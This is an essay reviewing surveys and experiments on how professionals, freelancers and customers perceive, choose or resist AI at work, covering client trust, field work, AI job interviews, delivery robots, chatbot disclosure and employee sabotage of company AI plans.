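Visual artists and designers in similar lines of work can differ widely over AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists, between October 2025 and January 2026. About 99% disliked generative AI, including 92% of all respondents who disliked it strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshis who find work through online platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI.

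Recruitment explains some of this contrast. Jiang and colleagues recruited most of their participants through the first author's social networks, and they acknowledge that a survey about AI's impact on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views. The 99% figure is therefore a poor estimate for artists in general.

The two groups also sell to different people. Most of the artists whose clients or superiors discouraged AI were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Those under pressure to use it tended to be employees of firms that wanted faster work. One illustrator found that publishers forbade AI while advertisers were more relaxed about it. The Bangladeshi freelancers' clients often want a cheap logo or banner, and one responded to a price quote with "I can do this with AI, too". Freelancing thus makes it easier for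 an illustrator whose customers want handmade work to refuse AI, but harder for a designer who competes on price.

The artists' reasons also differed. Some had tried AI and given up because the results were unusable. Others stopped when they learned that developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. Better images would not remove that second objection, though paying the artists might. The artists were also less united in their views of the future than in their dislike of AI. While 61% were negative about the future of their career, 17% were positive, some because they thought customers would value human work more.

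Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Suppose a designer charges $30 for a logo that takes her five hours, earning $6 an hour. With AI the logo takes one hour, so if she adopts it before her competitors, she earns $30 an hour. Once they adopt it too and the price drops to $5, she earns $5 an hour, less than at the start. But going back to working by hand would earn her only $1 an hour. So she can use AI every day and still wish that nobody had it.

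The interviews suggest this mechanism but don't prove it. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. One designer saw the going rate for a logo fall from at least five dollars to between one and three, and blamed inexperienced newcomers first and AI second.

### Different tasks or different beliefs

Two people in the same profession can disagree because they do different work or because they have different beliefs about the same work. A simple calculation can separate the two. Let w be the share of a worker's time that goes on a task, and b the share of that task she expects AI to take over. The share of her whole job that she expects to lose is the sum of w × b over her tasks. The difference between workers 1 and 2 is then

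Σ (w₁ − w₂) × average b + Σ (b₁ − b₂) × average w,

where the first sum comes from their tasks and the second from their beliefs.

Judith spends 90% of her time on manuals and contracts and 10% on novels, while Martin spends 30% and 70%. Both expect AI to take over 10% of the work on novels. For manuals and contracts, Judith expects 60% and Martin 40%. Overall, Judith expects to lose 55% of her work and Martin 19%. Of the 36-point difference, 24 points come from how they divide their time and 12 from their different expectations about manuals and contracts.

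For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and accountants, to complete a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. About 18,000 did. They judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time that particular tasks took an average worker in their occupation. Because the question was about the average worker, two accountants judging the same task should agree even if their own jobs differ. But views of the time savings varied widely, and people who had used ChatGPT saw more potential in it.

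Workers' beliefs about ChatGPT did not fully explain who used it. Humlum and Vestergaard showed a randomly chosen group of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do in their job. This closed 15% of the gap between the workers' estimates and the experts', but the group was no more likely to use ChatGPT over the next two weeks. Workers said employers' restrictions and a lack of training kept them from using it, and few cited fear of becoming redundant. Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT, and a gap between men and women remained even among colleagues at the same workplace with similar tasks. Younger and less experienced workers used it more. These figures are from ChatGPT's first year, and use has spread a great deal since.

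Some workers have mixed views about AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) asked 22 developers to choose their main worries about AI from a list. Some worried that it would automate their job away and some that it was more of a gimmick than a help, but these were not two separate groups. A developer may reasonably think that today's tools are overrated but that those available in five years won't be. Her answer to a poll could depend on whether the question makes her think of current or future tools.

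Workers' beliefs about who is at risk can also be self-serving. Sixteen of Hasan's 30 freelancers said that AI was replacing freelance work. Eleven of those 16 thought it was mainly replacing other people or other kinds of work, while the other five didn't exempt themselves. Of the 11, five pointed to beginners and people who don't update their skills, three to basic tasks and three to other sectors. A web developer, for example, thought that graphic design and content writing were in trouble but that web work was still in demand.

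The 11 were not necessarily biased, even though 25 of the 30 participants were students rather than experienced workers. Hasan interviewed only people who had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300, which may have excluded the beginners the 11 had in mind.

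## Client trust and field work as reasons to keep a human

People often argue for keeping human professionals because clients trust them or because part of their work happens in the field. Steve Hasker runs Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers and accountants. He writes in the company's *Future of Professionals Report 2026* that "the judgment, relationships and accountability remain human".

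Yamamura and Ohtake use a similar idea to explain why the licensed professionals in their Japanese survey did not seem especially opposed to AI. They suggest that lawyers can treat AI as a tool because it can't build trust with clients or gather evidence in the field. Their example of a licensed profession that AI might replace is accounting.

The survey data can't show whether lawyers and accountants differ in their views of AI. One variable covers lawyers, accountants and everyone else in a licensed occupation, so the model gives a single estimate for the whole group. That estimate could look the same whether lawyers welcomed AI and accountants opposed it, or nobody in the group felt strongly. The survey also has no question about client contact or field work.

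The contrast between accountants and lawyers is doubtful even as a description of their work. Many accountants advise the same clients for decades, and auditors visit warehouses to count stock, while some lawyers do research all day and rarely meet a client.

The conjecture holds only if clients want a human, professionals know this, and that knowledge makes people in some professions feel safer than people in others. Different studies address each condition.

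### Lawyers and accountants compared

In Thomson Reuters Institute's annual survey, *2024 Generative AI in Professional Services*, 94% of legal professionals saw generative AI as at least some threat to jobs in their industry, compared with 85% of tax and accounting professionals. Accounting Today took this to mean that accountants were slightly less likely to feel threatened, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

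Both figures include people who saw only a "minimal threat", about 35% of each profession. Without them, 59% of legal professionals and 49% of tax professionals remain. At the top of the scale the order reverses, with 17% and 19% seeing a major threat, though that difference is small enough to be chance. Later figures come from Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026):

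| AI's threat to jobs in the industry | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal: at least a minimal threat | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Tax and accounting: at least a minimal threat | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Legal: major threat | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Tax and accounting: major threat | 19% | 9% | 24% |

Lawyers were not clearly less worried than accountants in any of the three years. The tax figures also vary a lot from year to year. After the share fell to 9%, the Accounting Today opinion piece *Tax pros embrace AI, fear missing out more than losing jobs* said the days of fear were over, but a year later the share had more than doubled. Some of this variation probably comes from changes in who answered. The 2024 sample came from Thomson Reuters's own contact lists in five countries, while the 2026 survey covered 27 countries.

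These questions are about an industry in general, so they test the conjecture only loosely. A partner with loyal clients can feel safe and still expect the firm to hire fewer trainees. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that 49% of professionals in tax and accounting firms expect entry-level roles to decrease within two to three years. Clients usually trust the senior person they deal with, which may do little to protect the junior who checks the documents. One American law firm partner, a research attorney, told the Thomson Reuters Institute that AI would make them "redundant". That fear fits the conjecture about trust quite well, because a research attorney has few client relationships to rely on.

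Lawyers' biggest worry is the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal work by someone without a licence. Black reports in *AI in the legal profession* (2026) that the share who saw it as a major threat rose from 36% in 2025 to 50% in 2026. This does not fit easily with the idea that client trust will keep human lawyers in work, because an unlicensed chatbot would have few customers if clients insisted on a lawyer they trusted. But some of these lawyers may be worried about bad advice rather than lost business. An Australian lawyer described receiving letters full of errors from opponents who had no lawyer and had evidently used AI. Answering them cost the lawyer's own client money.

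The two professions differ much more in what they approve of. In a 2024 survey that Thomson Reuters Institute cites, only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, while 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with AI recommending tax strategies. Trust is one possible reason for the gap, but the questions are not equivalent. Giving legal advice is the core of a lawyer's job, and the law often reserves it for people with a licence. A tax recommendation may go first to the accountant, who then decides what to tell the client.

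Corporate clients seem keener on AI than the firms they hire. About two-thirds think their outside law and tax firms should use it, though fewer than a fifth require it. One chief legal officer told Thomson Reuters Institute that reluctant firms talk about quality, but added, "I think they are threatened by it". These clients support AI as an aid to professionals and may still want human lawyers.

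### What workers think would block automation

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, surveyed 20,262 American workers in March and April 2025 about what would keep a person in their job. *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* reports the survey. SHRM asked workers to assume that a technology could do their whole job autonomously, then say whether "real-world barriers" would still prevent the job from being automated. Those who said yes could choose any number of reasons from a list. SHRM repeated the survey with 14,245 workers in April 2026.

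Because workers had to take the technology as given, the question excludes doubts about its performance, much as Friis and Riley's question about better AI did. But it measures what workers expect, and a receptionist may expect customers to insist on a human while thinking they are unreasonable to do so.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least one barrier | 63.3% | 60.4% |
| Share of those jobs where client preference is a barrier | 73.6% | 62.7% |
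| Share of all jobs where client preference is a barrier | 47% | 38% |
| Group with the most barriers | Healthcare practitioners, 70.6% | Computer and mathematical, 78.2% |
| Group with the fewest barriers | Food preparation and serving, 57.4% | Food preparation and serving, 49.6% |

Client preference was the most common barrier in both 2025 and 2026, but it was less common in 2026. SHRM considers it plausible that clients are getting used to AI. SHRM also changed the list of reasons, though. In 2025 workers could choose client preference, legal requirements, cost or "other", and in 2026 they could also choose organisational constraints, such as company policy. A bank clerk whose manager insists on staffing the counter might have ticked client preference in 2025 as the closest option, and organisational constraints in 2026. If about one in seven of the people who would have ticked client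 preference under the old list switched like this, that would explain the whole fall.

Workers answered the question about barriers before choosing reasons, so the new option can't explain the smaller fall in the share of jobs with any barrier. Showing the old list to a random half of the 2026 sample would have revealed how much of the fall in client preference was real.

The trust explanation only partly fits SHRM's 2025 ranking. Workers in healthcare, education and social services, who all depend on personal relationships, reported the most barriers. But sales workers (59.1%) and personal care workers such as hairdressers (61.5%) reported fewer barriers than average, even though they deal with customers all day. Legal occupations (65.9%) were almost level with business and financial occupations (66.4%), which include accountants.

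The 2026 ranking fits the trust explanation poorly. Computer and mathematical occupations rose from 62.3%, slightly below average, to 78.2%, the highest of any group. The next two groups were architecture and engineering occupations and business and financial occupations, so the group that includes accountants ranked above the one that includes lawyers. Programmers and statisticians may well be trusted, but few people would have expected trust to protect them more than it protects nurses.

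SHRM suggests that people who work with AI every day learn where humans are indispensable. By workers' own estimates, at least half the tasks were automated in 51.2% of computer and mathematical jobs, up from 32% a year earlier. Workers who have kept their jobs through that change may know what is holding automation back, but they may also be looking for reasons to feel safe. Or they may be thinking of technical limits, such as the need to check AI's code for mistakes, even though respondents were told to assume there were none.

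SHRM reports the reasons only for all jobs combined, so we can't tell how many programmers were thinking of clients. Company policy may matter more to them, and the 2026 survey let them give it as a reason. The public seems to have little objection to automating this kind of work. Biostatisticians, who belong to the computer and mathematical group, had one of the five lowest repugnance scores in Friis and Riley's survey.

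SHRM's method also makes small differences between occupations hard to detect. It estimates each occupation's figure partly from the answers of people in similar occupations, which brings their figures closer together. In 2025, the figures for all but two of 831 occupations were above 50%. The wider spread in 2026 could come partly from a change in method, since SHRM gave less weight that year to people who reported unusually high or low levels of automation or AI use.

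The accuracy of SHRM's estimate of jobs at high risk depends heavily on whether workers are right about the barriers to replacing them. SHRM counts a job as high risk only if at least half its tasks are automated and no such barriers exist. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of jobs with at least half their tasks automated rose from 15.1% to 20%, but the share at high risk fell from 6% to 5.1% because workers in the most automated jobs reported more barriers.

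Since November 2022, job postings have fallen by about 25% in the half of occupations with the lowest risk, and by about 40% in those with higher risk. This is only partial evidence that barriers protect jobs, because SHRM's measure of risk combines automation with the absence of barriers, so automation alone could produce this pattern. A better test would compare equally automated occupations with and without barriers.

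### What clients prefer

Workers may be wrong about what their clients want, so it helps to ask the clients. In some experiments that do this, people don't know whether a human or an AI produced the advice, so their answers reflect how good it seems. If they know the source, their answers may also reflect a wish to deal with a human or a suspicion that AI makes mistakes.

Medicine has the clearest evidence of a preference for people. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) summarises an online experiment by Riedl and colleagues in which 1,183 people ranked a human doctor first, a doctor assisted by AI second and AI alone last. The details varied between medical specialties, but according to SHRM, people strongly preferred having a doctor present in all of them. The choices were hypothetical, and doubts about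 AI's accuracy, rather than a desire for human contact, could explain much of the result.

People can prefer AI's work to a human's when they judge the work itself. An Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), showed 275 people two summaries of a medical consultation, one by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. Of these people, 70.9% would rather have received the AI's summary, and 61.8% found it more empathetic or centred on the patient. Even those who mistakenly believed that AI had written the human's summary mostly preferred the AI's. But the survey used only one summary of each kind, so the result may be due as much to a weak human summary as to AI's ability. Patients may also accept an AI summary of a consultation but still want a doctor to conduct the consultation itself.

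Legal advice shows a similar pattern. Schneiders and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom how willing they would be to act on advice from a lawyer and from a chatbot on the same cases, including one in which a builder seems about to knock down the neighbour's house without permission. People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. This was true in a first experiment with 100 people, half of whom knew the source, and in a second with 78. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance, so mistaking the chatbot's advice for a lawyer's doesn't explain the preference.

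This finding is a problem for lawyers who think the quality of their advice is obvious, but it is weaker evidence about trust. The participants had no legal problem of their own, no lawyer they already knew, and no easy way to check whether either answer was right. Schneiders and colleagues also chose traffic, planning and property law because people in earlier research had said they were likely to consult chatbots about them. In that research, 58% were willing to consult a chatbot about tenancy law but only 25% about civil disputes, so lawyers who handle disputes may have more loyal clients.

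Style and source are easier to separate in financial advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts and the recommendation stayed the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

The style of the advice affected people's judgements more broadly than the label did. The planner's label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. When participants ranked all three versions without labels, they liked the planner's style best. However, no planner wrote that version. The researchers had AI write a first draft and then rewrote it by hand to sound like a planner. An AI could presumably learn to write that way too, so a preference for how professionals write gives them little protection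 from being replaced.

Another experiment, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), found that people showed no preference between a human financial adviser and a robot called FinBot, either in their trust or in how they invested. They did rate the human as slightly more dependable. Participants were not investing their own money, and some might have been more cautious with their savings.

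*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people recalled a significant emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human. Across the studies, between 63% and 76% chose the AI, even though emotional support is where we might expect people to want a human most. The human was an untrained stranger, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI to a therapist or a friend.

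Their reasons suggest that trust does not always favour humans. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental, and they thought the AI would be better at keeping a secret. Some clients may trust a machine because no person is there to judge them. Miles and colleagues, cited by Schneiders and colleagues, similarly found that people were more open to medical chatbots for embarrassing problems than for severe ones.

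In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute conversation with an AI or a human, regardless of which they had chosen. People rated the AI above the human only if they had chosen the AI. Another AI judged the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not participants had chosen it, so the difference in ratings seems to come from the participants themselves.

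Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Judging by the group sizes in Shi and colleagues' tests, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had initially chosen AI. Talking to an AI therefore raised the share by about two points, while talking to a human lowered it by about 17. Most of the difference came from people discovering that a stranger was less judgmental than they had feared, although Shi and colleagues emphasise that trying AI makes people more willing to choose it.

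That is encouraging for professionals whose clients meet them, but less so for those whose potential clients start with a chatbot and never meet them. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. When the conversations were personal, their preferences shifted from humans towards AI. The study had no comparison group that talked to a person instead, so it can't show whether regular human contact would have had the opposite effect.

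All these experiments involve strangers, while the conjecture is about relationships built over years. A longtime client may value their lawyer far more than any participant valued an anonymous paragraph of advice. The experiments are better evidence about new clients, whom professions also need.

### Work that has to happen on site

Field work protects human jobs even when client trust isn't a factor. A client may not care who inspects a boiler, but a chatbot can't go to the boiler to inspect it.

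We therefore learn little about field work from SHRM's question. Workers had to assume that the technology could do everything, including the on-site work, so a roofer who thinks no robot could manage a steep roof had to answer as if one could. Among occupations with a lot of physical or on-site work, installation, maintenance and repair workers reported somewhat more barriers than average in 2025 (67.4%), construction workers about as many (62.1%), and building and grounds maintenance workers fewer (58%). If people thought that on-site work should stay human even when machines could do it, we might expect higher figures.

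Surprisingly, construction workers already report a good deal of automation. In 2025, 14.5% of construction and extraction jobs had at least half their tasks automated, close to the average for all occupations. In 2026 that share was at least 25%, similar to office occupations. Workers may be counting ordinary machinery, or may have become more aware of automation, as SHRM suggests. But the figures don't support the idea that people who work on site see their jobs as unaffected by automation.

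WORKBank omits on-site tasks, and some exposure scores count them as unexposed by rule, so the public's ratings of occupations are more useful here. Friis and Riley's respondents were ready to automate the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, who have to be physically present, but not that of childcare workers. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents also rated a robot nanny as very low in acceptability. People seem to object to machines looking after someone rather than to machines doing on-site work. If so, better robots would threaten warehouse workers' jobs much more than nannies' jobs.

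Professionals could lose field work even without robots, because clients can do some of it themselves. In Schneiders and colleagues' case of the digger, the client is already next door, probably with a phone. He can film the builder and send the video to a lawyer or a chatbot. The evidence still has to come from the field, but a lawyer no longer has to gather it. Where the evidence is harder to recognise, such as a hairline crack caused by subsidence, the client might need AI to tell him where to point the camera.

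### A property surveyor's job

Property surveying combines field work with client trust. Rosa, an invented surveyor, inspects houses for people about to buy them. Each survey takes eight hours: three to travel to the house and inspect it, one and a half to look up records and prices, two and a half to write the report, and one to explain the findings to the buyer. Her firm does 100 surveys a week and employs 20 surveyors who each work 40 hours.

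Suppose AI takes over the records and the report, and Rosa spends half an hour checking the result. Next, the firm sends a technician with a drone and a camera to the house, and Rosa spends half an hour going through the images. Finally, AI also explains the findings to the buyer, and Rosa only checks the report and the images. If the number of surveys stays the same, the firm needs these staff:

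| Who does what | Surveyor's hours per survey | Surveyors | Technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa does everything | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| AI handles records and drafts the report | 4.5 | 11.25 | 0 |
| A technician also inspects the house | 2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| AI also explains the findings | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Throughout this example, every house needs somebody to do three hours of field work. But after the second change that person is a technician, who probably earns less than Rosa and didn't need her training. A robot that could climb into the roof space by itself would then threaten the technicians' jobs rather than the surveyors'.

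Client trust is likely to matter more after the inspection than during it, when the buyer probably isn't there and may not mind who holds the camera. Afterwards, she wants to ask whether the damp is serious and whether Rosa would buy the house herself. Keeping that conversation human doubles the number of surveyors in the last row, from 2.5 to five. The buyer also cares that someone will pay if the survey is wrong, but an AI company with good insurance could offer that too.

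Other clients may not need reassurance. A bank, for example, may only need to know whether the house is worth more than the loan. A court that wants an expert witness may insist on a surveyor who has been inside the house. Whether trust protects surveyors from being replaced therefore depends on who pays them, as it does for illustrators and logo designers.

Cheaper surveys might not create enough work to make up the difference. Some buyers who would have skipped a survey might commission one, but the lower price would probably have little effect on how many houses people buy.

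Rosa's reasons for feeling that her job is safe would also depend on the survey question. If a pollster asked whether AI could take her job, she might mention the roof space. If SHRM asked her to assume that a machine could do the whole job, she would mention her clients instead. To separate the two reasons, pollsters would have to ask buyers whether they would accept a machine's inspection if it were as good as Rosa's, whether they would accept a technician's, and whether they would let AI explain the results.

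Even if Rosa is right that a person will still visit every house and every buyer will still talk to a surveyor, the firm would need only five of its 20 surveyors.

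## What people do when AI is offered or imposed

Most studies of acceptance ask people to imagine a choice between a human and a machine. A few researchers have recorded what people do when both are available, or when a company leaves them no alternative. People often deal with AI more willingly than they say they would in surveys, though price, convenience and a lack of better options explain part of this.

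### Applicants who could pick their interviewer

People tended to resist AI in job interviews in the studies that Lu, Qin and colleagues reviewed, but a large field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), found the opposite. The experiment was run with PSG Global Solutions, a firm recruiting for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports 67,056 randomised applications, of which 53,660 were assigned to a human or the AI without a choice.

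The AI, a voice agent called Anna, identified itself as an AI at the start of the interview and followed the same question guide as the human recruiters. Applicants in all three groups knew that a human recruiter would later review the interview and decide whether to make an offer.

Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains some of this, because Anna could interview people at any hour, including right after they received the invitation. Remote applicants who eventually started a job waited an average of 0.6 days for an interview with the AI and 1.9 days for one with a human. About 82% of remote applicants chose the AI, compared with 69% of walk-in applicants, for whom scheduling presumably mattered less. The 12-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of easier scheduling, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and walk-in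 applicants may have wanted to avoid a queue.

Recruiters took longer to decide on interviews they had not conducted themselves, with a median of 6.7 days against 2.6, which more than offset the time saved earlier. Successful applicants who had talked to the AI therefore started work slightly later, though few applicants could have known this when they chose.

Applicants' opinions of AI made surprisingly little difference to their choice. Among those who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% picked the AI interviewer, as did 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. Picking the AI interviewer therefore didn't necessarily mean that an applicant favored AI in the workplace.

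People who chose the AI did slightly worse on the language and analytical tests. They may have hoped that a machine would judge them less harshly, as people in experiments by Shi and colleagues expected a chatbot to do.

Fewer applicants turned down the AI when it was the only option. About 22% of those with a choice wanted a human, but only 5% of the interviews that the firm assigned to the AI ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. If the two groups were alike, roughly three-quarters of the people who would have preferred a human went along with the AI anyway.

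Some applicants may have refused less openly. Applicants disengaged more often with the AI than with human recruiters (12% against 7%), and they were more often unavailable (14% against 9%). If both differences were entirely due to quiet refusal, total refusals would be about 15% instead of 5%, still below 22%.

Applicants who went through with the interview were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend whether they had an AI or a human interviewer, and they accepted job offers at similar rates. They found the AI less natural, but only 3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human.

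Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, although PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse than they did. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no fall in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the experiment, but he and Henkel had registered their plans in advance, which limits how much any interest in the outcome could have shaped the results.

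Humans made all the hiring decisions in the experiment, so it doesn't show that applicants would let AI make them. The jobs were also in call centres, where the interview may be little more than a hurdle. Someone applying to be a hospital's head of surgery would probably want to meet her future colleagues. And choosing to be interviewed by Anna doesn't mean an applicant agrees that recruiters should lose their jobs. Only 12% of the recruiters expected AI's effect on them to be generally positive.

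### Robots and couriers on Chinese campuses

*Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed orders at 32 Chinese university campuses where the logistics company Cainiao offered delivery by human couriers and robot vehicles. Users collected most parcels themselves. Between January and November 2024, they paid for delivery of 241,517 parcels through an app that let them choose a courier or a robot, and they chose a robot for 57% of them.

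That 57% is a poor measure of whether people like robots, because the two services often cost different amounts. Four stations changed one of their fees during the year, and Li and colleagues compared each of them with stations that left their fees alone:

| Change in the fee | Change in the robot's share of deliveries |
|---|---|
| Courier: from 2 yuan to 1 | −27 points |
| Courier: from 1 yuan to free | −20 points |
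| Robot: from 2.2 yuan to 2.8 | −1 point |
| Robot: from 1.5 yuan to 2.5 | −15 points |

In three of the four cases, a change of one yuan (about 14 US cents) moved between 15% and 27% of deliveries from robots to couriers. For these users, any advantage the robot had over the courier was worth less than 14 cents. In the choice rule from the section on theories, the value they placed on having a human bring the parcel, m, must have been close to zero or slightly negative. The exact figures would probably be different elsewhere, since there were only four stations and the third hardly reacted.

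Users were 11 percentage points more likely to choose robot delivery for sex toys, condoms or lingerie than for other parcels. This fits the finding that people are more open to medical chatbots for embarrassing problems. In bad weather, users were just under two points less likely to choose a robot, perhaps because they trusted couriers more in the rain. Robot deliveries were also less common when waits were longer.

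According to the paper's summary, a 1% rise in a parcel's value makes people 0.97% more likely to choose a robot. This misreads the statistical model, which uses the logarithm of the value. Even doubling the value would raise the probability by less than one percentage point, so users seem to have trusted robots about as much as couriers with expensive goods.

A user's previous choice was the best predictor of their next one. Compared with new customers, people who had last used a robot were 25 percentage points more likely to choose a robot, and people who had last used a courier were 50 points less likely to choose one. Li and colleagues interpret this as habit, but it could also reflect lasting differences in taste, or one service always being cheaper at a particular station.

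Couriers do field work, since parcels have to be carried to the door. That protected them from software but gave them little protection from a robot that could make the same trip. At two of the stations, though, a lower courier fee won deliveries back for them.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

An experiment from before ChatGPT suggested that customers buy much less when they know the seller is a machine. *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the call began with a disclosure, purchases fell by almost 80%. The disclosure didn't make the chatbots worse at selling, so the fall must have come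 from what customers thought of chatbots. They may have objected on principle, or expected bad service and hung up before they could find out.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot offer loads to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Telling drivers it was a chatbot reduced their response rate by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made drivers more responsive and partly offset the effect of disclosure. In the Philippine experiment, where Anna always disclosed that it was an AI, about 5% of interviews ended for that reason.

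These experiments don't by themselves show that resistance declined, because the technology improved between them and each measured something different. The results may depend just as much on what people stood to lose by refusing. A customer who hangs up on an unsolicited sales call loses almost nothing, while the driver may miss a load and the applicant may miss out on a job. If this explains the pattern, people's reluctance to talk to a machine may not have changed much since 2019, and companies could expect the most resistance where customers can most easily refuse.

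The newest evidence, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), reports a trial of a sales chatbot, Javo, sold by Tannenbaum's own firm. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned visitors to Javo or human staff on 20 websites where staff already answered live chats. Javo's chats included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Among visitors who sent at least one message, 11.26% of those assigned to Javo bought, booked or became a promising lead, compared with 11.20% of those assigned to staff. A conversation with Javo cost less than 2% as much as one with staff.

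This suggests that customers who are willing to chat with an AI buy about as readily as customers who chat with a person. But the comparison leaves out everyone who saw the AI chat and never typed anything. Suppose 10% of visitors would chat with a human but only 8% with an AI. Even if both groups bought at the same rate, the AI would make a fifth fewer sales through chat. The trial also had no version of Javo that didn't disclose it was an AI, so it can't show how disclosure affected sales.

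In many cases the alternative to AI is no service. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with 44,000 customers of an online retailer who asked for help before buying. According to Tannenbaum, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. Those customers accepted AI when the alternative was no help, a much easier test than accepting it in place of a person.

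Since August 2026, companies in the European Union have had a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion in Britain, found that a chatbot persuades people less if they know it is meant to persuade them. Disclosing that purpose may matter less in a shop, where customers can presumably guess that a sales assistant is there to sell them something.

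Customers who choose a chatbot may still want access to a human. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI for customer service also offer that access. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) explains that chatbots often act as gatekeepers, dealing with some requests and passing the rest to staff. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers at once and solves 60% of problems, while the queue for a human takes ten minutes. A customer who tries the chatbot first waits four minutes on average (40% of ten), compared with ten if she goes straight to the queue. She may therefore start with the chatbot even if she would rather talk to a person, and she still has good reason to insist that the bank keep the queue. The bank's records would show her choice of the chatbot but not her preference for a person.

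### Workers who refuse quietly

Customers can usually go elsewhere, but a worker whose employer introduces AI may have to use it or risk her job. Many workers may resist in secret. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) contains the much-quoted finding that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer sells AI software to companies and recommends such software as part of the solution.

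The figure depends on a very broad definition of sabotage. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that it includes refusing to use AI tools, producing poor work on purpose and tampering with performance reviews to make AI look bad, but also using unapproved AI tools and entering confidential company information into public ones. The last two may break company rules, but they aren't necessarily resistance to AI. An analyst might paste a sales report into ChatGPT because her employer's own tool is slow.

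Employees don't seem to have applied this definition consistently either. In the same survey, 35% said they had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but only 29% admitted to any sabotage, so some of the 35% must not have counted this as sabotage.

Fear for one's job was the most common reason for sabotage, but only 30% of those who admitted to sabotage cited it, or about 9% of all employees surveyed. Almost as many (28%) cited security risks, while 26% thought AI diminished their creativity or value and 26% blamed a badly executed strategy. Those who blamed the strategy might be happy to use AI that worked.

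The sample is also an odd one for measuring refusal. Writer surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in five countries, and all the employees already used AI at work. The survey therefore left out people who refused AI altogether but included those who broke the rules by using too much of it. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025) reports that 41% of Generation Z employees admitted to sabotage in Writer's previous survey. The rise to 44% could easily be chance.

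Half of American employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year by February 2026, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 of them (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Gallup data reported by Fortune show that 46% of those who had AI available but didn't use it preferred their current way of working, and about four in ten cited ethical objections, worries about privacy or doubts that AI could help them. Only the ethical objection is clearly one of principle. A preference for the current way of working could reflect anything from pride in a craft to reluctance to learn new software.

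Some workers only pretend to comply. In June 2026, the company Software Finder surveyed 1,005 employed Americans, half of whom said they were actively resisting new AI tools. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 13% had faked using AI while doing the task by hand. They have reason to pretend. In Writer's survey, 77% of executives said that people who refused to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion, and 60% were considering dismissing those who wouldn't adopt it. Under such threats, employees probably overstate their AI use to managers, and even real use is weak evidence of approval. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found visual artists whose employers or clients had forced them to use AI.

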